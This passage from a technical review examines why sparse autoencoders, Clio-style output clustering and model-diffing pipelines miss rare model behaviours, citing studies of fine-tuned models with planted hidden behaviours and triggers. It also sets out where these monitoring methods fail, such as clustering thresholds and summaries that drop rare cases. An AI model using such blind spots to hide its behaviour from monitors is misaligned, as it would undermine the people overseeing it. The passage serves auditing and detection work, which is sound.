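Researchers could rely less on suspicion by training SAEs for many domains. When Koriagin and colleagues applied all three of their second SAEs together, explained variance on UN debates fell only from 0.774 to 0.770. A large collection of such SAEs therefore looks feasible, though each would need about a billion training tokens. However, searching subject by subject would still be a poor way to find a behaviour that is rare in every subject.

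Another option is to select text by a signal other than its subject. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B whose main training set consists of 1,000 pieces of reasoning that received a high reward and 1,000 that received a low one. The reward affects only the choice of text, so nobody has to specify what distinguishes good reasoning from bad. But someone must still decide that the reward is worth examining, and the reward is an imperfect guide to reasoning quality. As the title suggests, one confound is whether the solution is complete.

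### The tilted loss

Other corrections need no seed because they change how training weighs the examples it already has. Muhamed and colleagues tried one of these, the tilted loss, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, had proposed for machine learning in general. Instead of averaging the losses L₁ to L_N, training minimises

L̃(t) = (1/t) log[ (1/N) Σ exp(tLᵢ) ]

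The number t is the tilt. As t approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. In each training step, the gradient for example i has weight

wᵢ = exp(tLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tLⱼ)

Suppose 99 examples have a reconstruction loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.04, and each example has 1% of the weight. At t = 2, the tilted loss is about 2.71, and the example with the loss of 5 has about 97% of the weight. If its loss is high because it contains a feature that the SAE lacks, training now strongly pushes the SAE to learn that feature, however rare it is.

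For SAEs, Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion. With a tilt of t = 500, a token whose loss is 0.02 higher than that of every other token in a batch of 4,096 gets about 84% of the weight. Training therefore comes close to minimising the largest loss in each batch.

They first tried this on a very small model trained on children's stories, using SAEs with 64 latents. Tilting reduced the error on rare words but slightly raised the average error. It also made the latents' directions more varied. When the researchers fine-tuned specialised SAEs for physics with a tilted loss, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens that latents promoted. Because they scaled these results so that each SAE's total was 1, a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that the latents covered more rare tokens. The tilted SAEs matched ordinary fine-tuning at preserving Gemma's predictions only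 when about 85 to 100 latents were active per token.

Tilting also produced some latents that fire on a wider range of inputs, which the researchers describe as giving up precision for recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations predicted latent activity better for the tilted SAE than for the one given ordinary fine-tuning. But a broad latent may be less useful for working out exactly what the model is doing. Among the first ten latents in the tilted physics SAE, those active on physics papers responded to the digit 0, mathematical notation and punctuation.

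A more basic problem is that tokens with a high loss do not necessarily contain rare features. Suppose that most tokens have a loss between 10 and 30 for unrelated reasons. A missing feature with a squared size of 1 will seldom make its token the worst in the batch, so tilting will not help to recover it. Although the tilted loss reduces the disadvantage of rare features, it puts small features at a greater disadvantage.

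A positive tilt also gives more weight to outliers and corrupted data. Li and colleagues say this explicitly, and they used a negative tilt for noisy data. In one experiment, they predicted the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40% of the training answers with random ones. A tilt of −2 reduced the test error from 2.83 to 1.10, close to the 1.07 they got by removing the random answers. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, also give their guarantees against noisy outliers for negative tilt. Rare features require a positive tilt, so an SAE trained with a large one may learn latents for garbled text.

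These experiments did not involve SAEs, but language model activations also contain extreme values. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that the longest activation in its training data was about 15 times the median length. Because the loss is a squared error, the same proportional error adds 225 times as much to the loss on that token as on one of median length. The paper caps lengths at about the 95th percentile before training its SAEs, which would be a sensible precaution with a tilted loss too. Delisle and Tan found that error along the dominant direction made up less than 0.3% of the total, so massive activations may be less of a danger than they seem. However, they used an ordinary loss, and their result may not hold for a tilted loss, which gives the most weight to the tokens with the largest errors.

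Li and colleagues partly solve the problem by tilting at two levels. A negative tilt within each group of examples suppresses outliers, while a positive tilt between groups protects small groups. This worked well when a dataset had both noisy labels and rare classes. However, it requires knowing which group each example belongs to. For an SAE, someone would have to identify the rare material in advance, so the original objection still applies.

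### Ensembles and faster learning

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, extend the idea behind SAE Boost to general text. They train eight SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by the earlier ones, so no one has to choose a domain. They also average the reconstructions of eight SAEs trained from different random starts. For comparison, they train a single SAE with as many latents as eight of the smaller ones combined.

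On Gemma 2 2B, the sequence explained 99.5% of the variance, the averaged SAEs 97.4% and the single large SAE 94.8%. The sequence's latents were also more reproducible between training runs than the large SAE's. Later SAEs in the sequence seemed to learn more specific latents. In Pythia-160M, the first SAE had a latent for programming vocabulary in general, while the last had one for terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". But these are individual examples, and the researchers did not score rare features separately. When they used single latents to classify text, the sequence was not consistently better than the large SAE.

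In theory, a sequence of SAEs should also discover features in much the same order as one large dictionary, though it may use its latents more efficiently. Suppose that the first SAE misses two features, which contribute 0.01 and 0.0001 to the average loss. They contribute the same amounts to the second SAE's loss, so learning the first feature would still reduce that loss a hundred times as much as learning the second.

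Several methods from 2026 change the training process more directly. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE with a higher sparsity penalty for latents that fire often and a lower one for underused latents. This spreads activity over more of the dictionary, but a latent that fires more often does not necessarily represent a rare feature.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduces BeFOND, a method that compensates for frequency when it updates the latents' directions. For a single isolated feature of frequency p, the error in the direction after training for a time s shrinks in proportion to

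exp(−ηps) with ordinary gradient descent

exp(−ηs) with the correction

Here η sets the speed of learning. Without the correction, a feature present on one token in 100,000 takes 20,000 times as long to learn as one present on one token in five. Most SAEs train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each update based on recent gradients. In a simplified analysis, Adam reduces this disparity, but the rarer feature still takes at least 141 times as long to learn (the square root of 20,000).

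BeFOND has a better test of rarity than SAE Boost or the ensembles. On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, the researchers scored detection of the rarest quarter separately, and BeFOND beat every standard SAE they tried. After 1,000 updates, it scored higher on these features than versions with ordinary gradient updates did after 100,000. However, the features' frequencies ranged from 40% to 0.05%, so even the rarest occurred about once in 2,000 examples, thousands of times more often than the concepts missing from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

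On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers did not measure rare features separately. When BeFOND had 524,288 latents, a single latent could classify texts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best standard SAE trained on the same number of tokens. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* applies a similar correction to the decoder of an ordinary TopK SAE. This raised the average similarity between the latents and a set of planted features from 0.167 to 0.480, and the share of latents that ever fired from 22% to 62%.

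In the BeFOND analysis, the correction changes how quickly the latents' directions approach their best values, but not what those values are. It should help when a rare feature has a latent available and training would otherwise end too soon. If the model has many more features than the SAE has latents, the lowest loss still comes from representing the most common and largest features. No reweighting can recover a feature that never occurs in the training text. Recovering it requires different text and some idea of where to find that text.

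## Why clustering outputs favours large and visibly distinct groups

Output clustering uses no SAE, so dictionary size, reconstruction loss and SAE training text can't explain what it misses. It still favours common and conspicuous behaviours, because each stage of the pipeline can lose rarer or subtler ones, and later stages can't recover them. A behaviour reaches the reader only if it appears in the summaries, its examples lie close together in the embedding, they form their own cluster, that cluster meets any minimum size, and the behaviour appears in the cluster's label.

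### What the summary leaves out

A summary contains only what the model writing it was asked for. In Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024 and has since renamed Anthropic Insights, the usual questions concern the user's request or task, and the answer is at most two sentences long. If a user asks for help with a cover letter, the summary will mention a cover letter whether or not the assistant flattered the user, so the flattery can't form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the choice of question determines which conversations end up close together, so asking about prompting style gives different groups from asking about the topic.

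Summaries can also leave out some of what the question does ask for. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and found that 96% were accurate. The main failures were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes omitted some of the user's requests. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic.

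The obvious correction is to ask about the model's behaviour directly. This requires some idea of what to look for, though a question such as "does the assistant push back on the user?" is still much broader than a test for one behaviour. It can also lead to reports of behaviours that barely exist. According to Anthropic, if Claude is asked for a criticism of every conversation, it will find one every time, however minor. The company recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", or using a classifier to select relevant conversations first. It also warns that Clio's published accuracy figures cover only questions about topics, and that the original study did not validate questions about model behaviour.

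Badly worded questions are hard to detect because researchers using the tool don't read the underlying conversations. In a pilot run by Anthropic (2026), three outside research groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

### What the embedding treats as similar

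An embedding reflects topic, format and style as well as behaviour. A dispute about the "Artificial Hivemind" shows how much this can affect the clusters. Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave this name to the tendency of different language models to give similar answers. In their main example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

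*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and the same embedding model. It also had Claude Fable 5 read each of the 750 responses and record what the response compared time to, without using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses and a weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Some responses made several comparisons. In a set of responses that Jiang and colleagues supplied from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. One answer dominated, and the description of two clusters left out most of the many uncommon ones.

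The original description referred to a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. In the new data, the two dimensions with the most variance accounted for only 25–41% of the total, and reaching 90% took between 60 and 110 dimensions. Such a plot shows the largest differences and can place responses that differ in other ways on top of one another.

Clustering in many more dimensions did not recover the labelled groups either. Three algorithms found 42, 5 and 4 clusters in the responses from Jiang and colleagues. About nine in ten of these responses mention a river, so most of the 42 clusters probably divide the river metaphors by wording.

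Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how similar two responses to the same prompt are when they express different ideas. The median cosine similarity of such pairs was 0.70–0.72, compared with about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts. The embedding therefore strongly reflects the shared prompt, and a response with an unusual idea may be almost as close to the common responses as they are to one another. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the similarity that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the homogeneity seems to be real.

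The labels have a weakness too. Of the 750 responses, 132 offered a list of metaphors instead of choosing one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. Among the responses that committed to one metaphor, a river accounted for 85.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise diversity by the "effective number" of comparisons, the number of equally common ones that would be as diverse:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

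Here pᵢ is the share of comparison i. For the committed responses, N was 1.86. This value comes from one very large group and several small ones, so it is not evidence for two clusters.

### How k-means divides a large group

k-means places k centres among the embeddings and assigns each response to the nearest. It then moves the centres to reduce the total squared distance between responses and their centres. Like an SAE's reconstruction loss, this total gives most weight to whatever is common or varies a lot.

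Suppose a clustering algorithm must divide 10,000 responses into two clusters. Of these, 9,900 are common and vary along one axis with standard deviation σ. The other 100 show a rare behaviour and lie together at distance d from the centre of the common group, perpendicular to that axis.

One option is to cut the common group in half. If its variation is Gaussian, the centre of each half lies about 0.8σ from the centre of the whole, and the total squared distance falls by

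(2/π) × 9,900 × σ² ≈ 0.64 × 9,900 × σ² ≈ 6,300σ²

The other option is to give the rare group its own cluster, which saves

(9,900 × 100 / 10,000) × d² = 99d²

The distance d between the groups must exceed about 8σ before k-means does better by separating them than by splitting the common group. At 5σ, the rare group would stand well apart on a plot that included the direction separating the two, but k-means would still do better by splitting the common group and leaving the rare responses mixed in with it.

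More generally, if the rare group makes up a share q of the responses, it gets its own cluster when

d > 0.8σ / √q

For a behaviour in 1 of 10,000 responses, this distance is 80σ.

Using more clusters helps a lot, because the same calculation then applies within each cluster, where q can be much larger. Tamkin and colleagues assumed 1,000 clusters of 100 conversations each when they estimated the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations would have about ten examples in such a sample. If all ten fell into a cluster with 100 other conversations, they would need to be only about 2.6σ away from the others to justify a separate cluster, where σ is now the spread within that cluster. But if the embedding groups conversations by topic, the ten examples may end up in ten different clusters. Each is then one conversation among about 100 others,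 and the required distance is 8σ again.

These distances are approximate, since real embeddings vary in hundreds of directions and k-means can produce different clusters from different starting points. Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the size of the dataset but do not publish the values, because they say these could reveal how much coordinated activity is likely to go undetected as a distinct cluster.

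### Density-based clustering and noise

Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN avoid this competition between groups. They find regions where points lie closer together than in the surrounding space and accept a region as a cluster if it contains enough points. They label all other points "noise". If the 100 rare responses in the example lie close together, they could form a cluster at 5σ or less, however large the common group is.

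Requiring a minimum number of points per cluster can also exclude rare behaviours. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) uses HDBSCAN with a minimum of ten to group test tasks by which models fail them. In a set of multi-turn conversations, the smallest cluster had exactly ten tasks. Two GPT models and two Claude models failed most of these, while a DeepSeek model failed none. Saban treats the pattern as a hypothesis for a larger study, but the cluster would not have formed with one task fewer. A sample of 100,000 responses has only about a 54% chance of containing at least ten examples of a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000 responses.

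Rare behaviours may also be too varied to form a dense region. If the examples differ in topic and wording, they will probably be classified as noise, along with many ordinary responses. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, which studied how gpt-oss-20b reasons while moving through a small grid world. They clustered the model's activations on 25,000 sentences sampled from its reasoning. HDBSCAN produced well-separated clusters but classified 77.1% of the sentences as noise.

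The sentences all concerned the same simple task, and many were probably just too spread out in activation space to be clustered, so that figure does not mean that three-quarters of the reasoning was unusual. Okcu and colleagues used k-means with 12 clusters instead, because it assigns every sentence to a cluster. Their clusters contain more than 2,000 sentences on average, which suits their aim of tracking broad stages of reasoning but would be unlikely to isolate something rare. They had also reduced the activations to the 100 directions with the most variance, which discarded 22% of the variance before clustering.

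### Thresholds and labels

Clio's privacy rule, which discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, removes additional small groups. Anthropic has not published either minimum. The samples in its 2026 pilot contained about 250,000 conversations each. If the minimum were 100 conversations, a behaviour that occurred in fewer than 1 in 2,500 conversations could not have its own cluster, even with perfect summaries and embeddings.

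According to the 2026 appendix, Anthropic merges some of the clusters that are too small, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. The company also plans to raise the minimums substantially. Privacy testers at Imperial College London could not identify any users from the pilot's results, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Higher minimums would make such links harder to establish, but would also hide more of the uncommon behaviours.

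Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic skips the thresholds and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. Even without the thresholds, a rare behaviour can still be lost in the summary, the embedding or the k-means step.

Clio's 94% accuracy on synthetic conversations is weak evidence of how well it finds rare behaviours. The test had 20 categories averaging about 970 conversations each, and the researchers gave Clio the category names, so it only had to form small clusters and assign each one to the right category. On harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. When Clio had to create the categories itself, it put many questions about geopolitics into a cluster about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Neither the original evaluation nor the 2026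 documents report a test with categories of only a few conversations.

A behaviour that gets through every other stage can still be missing from the cluster's title. Claude writes each title after reading 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. The instructions ask for a title that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. If 2% of a cluster's conversations show some behaviour, the sample will contain one example on average and has a 36% chance of containing none.

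Harmful behaviour may be an exception. Clio's instructions encourage specific descriptions of harm, and Anthropic warns that a cluster's title tends to emphasise its most concerning conversations. This may help a small amount of misuse stand out, but it doesn't help with harmless quirks, and it makes titles a poor guide to the typical conversation in a cluster.

### Grouping by behaviour more than topic

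If embeddings mostly reflect topic, one solution is to add a direct measurement of behaviour. Saban does this for 1,253 test tasks that at least one leading model failed. Each task has a vector for the meaning of its text and another that records which of 18 models passed it. Saban scales both to length 1 and joins them:

z = [α z_text, (1 − α) z_behaviour]

The distance between two tasks then depends on both meaning and behaviour. When α is 0.1, the squared difference in meaning has only 1/81 the weight of the squared difference in behaviour.

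| Weight on text (α) | Clusters | Tasks classed as noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (behaviour only) | 16 | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 16.4% |
| 1 (text only) | 15 | 45.2% |

Clustering by text alone left 566 tasks outside any cluster, compared with about 38 at the chosen setting. Only 40% of the clusters found from text included tasks from more than one benchmark, compared with over 80% of those found from behaviour. Some science questions, for instance, shared a behaviour cluster with mathematics problems because the same models failed both.

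The comparison supports using behaviour, but the best value of α is uncertain. Noise was much higher at 0 and at 0.3 than at 0.1, so the 3.0% may be partly due to chance. Saban reports choosing α by the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, but this score was higher at both neighbouring settings. Twelve of the models also had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. This makes tasks from those three benchmarks look alike in 12 of the 18 behavioural dimensions, whatever the models would have done.

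The clusters were useful for choosing a few test tasks. Saban built them without one model's results, then used them to select 50 tasks for testing that model. The resulting ranking of the model's weaknesses had a correlation of 0.81 with the full ranking, compared with 0.34 for random selection and 0.64 for sampling evenly across benchmarks. With 100 tasks, sampling evenly across benchmarks did slightly better than using the clusters. The test favours Saban's method somewhat, because the weaknesses it ranks are failure rates on the same clusters that guided the selection.

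The method needs a record of passes and failures, so someone must already have decided what counts as a correct answer. It can reveal an unexpected pattern among known failures, but not a habit that no test measures. Removing topic details from open-ended responses before embedding them, as Zhong and colleagues do with agents' actions, is a rougher way to achieve something similar.

### Searching within groups and among the noise

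Clustering a large cluster again on its own makes small groups within it a larger share of the data. If the 100 rare responses fall into a cluster of 1,000, they make up 10% of it instead of 1% of the whole sample, and the distance they need falls from 8σ to 2.5σ. Saban splits any cluster with more than 200 tasks, first by behaviour and then, if that fails, by text. Only one cluster, with 278 tasks, was large enough, and it split into two. One split is too little evidence to judge how often splitting reveals something new.

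Filtering before clustering has the same effect. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations related to American politics and ran Clio only on those. Staff then examined suspicious clusters and removed some accounts, mostly for ordinary campaigning that broke the company's rules. A filter, like a seed for a specialised SAE, helps only if someone chooses the right subject. Comparing two models' answers can also make a small group stand out, and nobody has to choose a subject first.

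Another remedy is to inspect the points that a density-based method discards. A person could read 38 tasks, but not the roughly 19,000 sentences that HDBSCAN left out in the grid-world study. A discarded set that large needs further sorting, perhaps by clustering it again with a different embedding or by scoring each item separately. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning 200 conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. A score like this could flag a single extreme conversation that belongs to no cluster, but only if the rater would recognise that kind of behaviour as concerning.

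### When large groups are the right result

A method that highlights large groups is useful for finding out what users mostly do. In a later report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24% of sampled conversations. A list that gave every rare task the same prominence as these would be less useful for this purpose.

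A cluster's size can also expose a problem. Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the cluster led investigators to a network of automated accounts. A search for unusual individual conversations would probably have missed the network.

Even for common behaviours, cluster size is only a rough measure of frequency. Anthropic warns that small differences in how Claude describes a behaviour can split one topic across several clusters, and that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. To measure frequency, it recommends classifying conversations into fixed categories, then using clusters to see what each category contains.

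## Whether describing outputs finds more than reading activations

Model diffing can test some of these explanations directly, because different methods can compare the same two models' answers to the same prompts. If SAEs pick up words more than behaviour, a language model that describes the outputs should find differences that an SAE misses. If clustering loses small groups, the SAE should have the advantage, because each latent has its own count and doesn't depend on having similar examples nearby.

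### The two pipelines

Kempf and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat and collected one response to each from both models. Their language-model pipeline then has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two responses and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
2. The pipeline removes the models' names, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" can fall into the same cluster. It embeds the descriptions, compresses the vectors to 30 dimensions and groups them with HDBSCAN.
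3. Gemini summarises each cluster as a hypothesis specific enough to test on new data.
4. The pipeline restores the names and attributes the behaviour to the model that most of the descriptions named. It drops the cluster if that majority is below 65%.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, designed the SAE pipeline, which Kempf and colleagues adapted:

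1. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every response, and an SAE with 65,536 latents decomposes the reader's activations at one layer.
2. For each latent, the pipeline calculates the share of each model's responses on which the latent fires at least once.
3. It ranks the latents by the difference between the two shares.
4. Gemini relabels the top latents, using examples where they fire and examples where they don't, and combines the labels into hypotheses.

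Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the responses. Kempf and colleagues also included the prompts, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?".

Both pipelines use only the text that the compared models produce. The activations in the SAE pipeline come from a separate reader model that processes this text, so the comparison is between two ways of describing text.

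The ranking step also limits how rare a behaviour can be and still be found. Jiang and colleagues considered at most 200 latents, and only those whose firing rates differed between the two models by more than 3 percentage points. A latent for a behaviour that appears in 1% of one model's responses and none of the other's would be excluded, however clear the behaviour was. Lowering the cut-off would admit more noise. With 1,000 independent responses per model, a latent that fires on 10% of both models' responses will show a gap of at least 3 points by chance about one time in 40, and the SAE has tens of thousands of latents.

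### The case for the SAE

Peng and colleagues argue that an SAE suits open-ended discovery because it supplies a list of concepts that is broad enough to contain surprises but short enough to search. The concepts can be precise, such as "rabbit" instead of "animal". Errors do less harm than in a detector, because a researcher can check each suggested concept against the text and then ignore the latent. They cite work by Movva and colleagues on finding concepts that predict an outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline. There, an SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models did.

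This argument is stronger against classifiers than against a language model that lists differences, which doesn't need a named concept either.

Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches. In three tests, they looked for what distinguished one model (Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini 2.5 Pro) from nine other leading models. In three more, they compared two sets of responses, such as those from a model before and after fine-tuning. They measured coverage, the share of responses for which at least one hypothesis was true of the target model's response and of no other. The SAE had better coverage in the tests with many models, and a judge confirmed more of its hypotheses. With two sets of responses, its coverage was similar or slightly worse.

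They suggest that language models lose information when they summarise or cluster their own descriptions. Describing a difference among ten responses in one short sentence is hard, and merging hundreds of such sentences without losing detail is harder. An SAE can express only the concepts in its dictionary, but its results are easy to add up because the same latents apply to every response. Generating hypotheses with language models alone also used 2 to 8 times as many tokens as using an SAE.

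The clustering baseline described Gemini 2.5 Pro's openings more vaguely than the SAE pipeline did. The SAE pipeline reported that the model opens with phrases such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!", which was 50.9 percentage points more common than in any other model. The clustering baseline reported "conversational, engaging" opening remarks, with a difference of only 13.1 points. But the SAE pipeline did not always do better. Both methods found that Grok-4 tends to end by offering more help, with a difference of about 46 points, and only the language-model baselines reported that GPT-OSS-120B tends to add "TL;DR" summaries, with a difference of about 17 points.

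The clustering baseline was also rather weak. It always divided the differences into 10 clusters with k-means and labelled each from the five descriptions nearest its centre, which would lose smaller groups for the reasons covered earlier. When Jiang and colleagues used datasets with known differences, simply asking GPT-5 to describe the main difference scored 0.90 on film genres, compared with 0.75 for the SAE, and 0.78 on changes of tone, compared with 0.80 for the SAE. Kempf and colleagues instead used HDBSCAN, which doesn't fix the number of clusters, but they compared only pairs of models. The SAE's advantage with many models may therefore be real, but it hasn't been tested against this stronger baseline.

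### Frequency and accuracy

To judge the hypotheses, Kempf and colleagues used 500 prompts that neither pipeline had seen. For each hypothesis and pair of responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which response showed the behaviour more strongly, or answered that neither did. It did not know which model the hypothesis favoured. Let J be 1 if it chose the predicted model, −1 if it chose the other and 0 if it chose neither. Then

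frequency f = share of all pairs with J ≠ 0

accuracy acc = share of those pairs with J = 1

Frequency measures how often the hypothesis applies, and accuracy measures how reliably it points to the right model when it does. Jiang and colleagues had used the difference in how often a behaviour appears in each model's responses. In terms of J, this is the share of correct choices minus the share of wrong ones:

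combined score = f × (2 × acc − 1)

Multiplying the two quantities hides rare but reliable behaviours, as three hypotheses about the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice show:

| Hypothesis about the retrained model | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.034 |
| Often makes up or misstates facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.167 |
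| Gives much shorter responses | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.730 |

The combined score puts harmful advice far below the other two behaviours, although harmful advice matters most for safety. The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to 17 of the 500 pairs, and the judge chose the retrained model every time, which would happen by guessing about once in 131,000 attempts. Its score of 0.034 is the same as that of a hypothesis that applied to all 500 pairs and led the judge to the right model only 51.7% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

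Very rare behaviours remain hard to confirm even when the two measures are separated. A hypothesis that applies to only two pairs has a one in four chance of being right on both by luck. Five correct choices out of five would still happen by luck about 3% of the time, and a behaviour needs a frequency of 1% to appear in five of 500 pairs.

### What each pipeline reported

Across the three pairs of models, the two pipelines' hypotheses had similar frequency and accuracy. The clearest difference was how abstract the hypotheses were. Three language models rated each one from 1, for a pattern in single tokens, to 5, for a general tendency or attitude. The language-model pipeline's hypotheses averaged between 3.8 and 4.3, and the SAE pipeline's between 2.4 and 3.5.

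The language-model pipeline reported that the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite "uses tables to present organized and structured information", which scored 3.0. The SAE pipeline's version, about pipe and hyphen characters, scored 1.33. This supports the view that token-level latents favour lexical cues over behaviour, but the difference mattered little here, because the two hypotheses had almost the same accuracy (96.5% and 95.7%) and anyone who knows Markdown can recognise a table from its syntax. The SAE pipeline was better at reporting a rise in mathematical notation (LaTeX equations appeared in 11.1% of responses, up from 5.2%), which the language-model pipeline mentioned only indirectly, as something the older version lacked.

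A focus on cues does more harm when the cue is irrelevant. One SAE hypothesis about Qwen was that the retrained model used more connecting words, such as "or" and "and", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Another described harmful or counter-intuitive advice, "often presented as a simplified or overly confident solution". It applied to 17.2% of pairs with 96.5% accuracy, so the SAE pipeline did detect the bad advice. The hypothesis's higher frequency doesn't mean that the pipeline found more harmful advice, though, because the description also fits harmless answers that are short and overconfident.

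The SAE pipeline missed the fall in Qwen's average response length from 496 tokens to 68, which the other pipeline found. One likely reason is its bias towards words. Another may be that it records whether a latent fires anywhere in a response, and a short response has fewer tokens on which a latent can fire. If a latent fires on one token in 200 in both models, independently of the other tokens, it will fire at least once in about 92% of 496-token responses but only 29% of 68-token ones. A change in length could therefore appear as large differences in many unrelated latents, none of which has a label about length.

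The SAE pipeline can detect length when a token marks it. In the Gemma pair, it reported shorter answers and linked them to the end-of-message marker. That hypothesis applied to 32.7% of pairs, while the language-model pipeline's plainer description of short answers applied to 83.0%.

Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that works token by token but doesn't use an SAE. It finds points in a response where the two models' next-token predictions differ strongly, then samples 20 continuations from each model. The differences it found were mostly in formatting, such as whether a heading used Markdown's heading syntax or bold text. So starting from individual tokens may be enough to favour superficial differences, even without an SAE.

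### The assumption that neither pipeline found

Both pipelines missed the Gemma model's assumption that its user is a woman, though they reported real side effects of its training, including shorter answers, repetition and made-up facts. The training had worked, because the model showed the assumption when Kempf and colleagues asked it questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?".

To find out why the pipelines missed the behaviour, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to bring out an assumption about gender. Only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. They then sampled 200 responses to each of these prompts from both the original and the retrained model. Two judges found that fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user. At that rate, a set with one response to each of the 57 prompts would contain fewer than four examples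 on average.

A larger sample from the same source would not have solved the problem. The researchers rated 19,855 WildChat prompts and kept the 513 highest-scoring ones, but still found no significant difference between the models. The original model assumed a female user about as often as the retrained one, or slightly more often. Any method based on outputs would therefore have had practically no difference to find on these prompts.

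Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in both pipelines, was also unreliable. Two responses about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but it classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. A better judge might have found a few more examples, but it could hardly have created a consistent difference.

This failure shows how specific the right context can be. Even the 513 prompts, which a model found by searching for this exact behaviour, did not bring it out. One reason may be that the Gemma model had learned the assumption from first-person questions, in which someone asks for advice about their own life. A request for a travel article can touch on gender without resembling such a question. When the model wrote about staying safe in Morocco, it addressed the reader as a woman in only 30% of its responses. Kempf and colleagues suggest writing prompts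 to bring out the behaviour, which would probably work here, but that again requires suspecting the behaviour first.

### Choosing prompts during the search

An AI agent can write its own prompts, rather than use a fixed set, and follow up on anything odd. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that questions two models for up to ten rounds, with up to five responses per prompt from each. The agent starts from one of 50 short, varied prompts, can then take any direction it chooses, and must test its hypothesis before reporting it.

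The agent found some behaviours that a general sample of prompts would probably have missed. When asked for a short story about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's sex and name.

To test the agent on known differences, the researchers gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only when a prompt had a certain property. Some of these triggers appeared in all 50 starting prompts, and others in few or none. The agent worked out that a model avoided the letter "e" whenever a prompt contained quotation marks, although only 6 of the starting prompts did. But when the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the starting prompts contained, one run reported only an unrelated difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?". In general, the agent was better at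 identifying what had changed than what triggered the change.

In 50 runs, the agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender. It reported instead that the retrained model gave shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to mention being an AI before offering help in a crisis. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the test model, arguing that fine-tuning had side effects more salient than the intended behaviour. That is partly fair, but real updates also change many things at once, so a useful search has to find the less obvious differences too. The agent's instructions make this harder because they allow a run to end as soon as the agent has confirmed one difference. Telling the agent what earlier runs found might help.

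### Whether the model's own activations would have helped

Kempf and colleagues think that access to the Gemma model's own activations could plausibly have revealed the assumption. There is some evidence for this from the researchers who created the model, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They gave a small "auditor" model one of the Gemma model's responses, along with words or SAE latents extracted from its activations. To choose the latents, they multiplied each one's average activation by a term that favours rarity:

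score = average activation × log(1/d)

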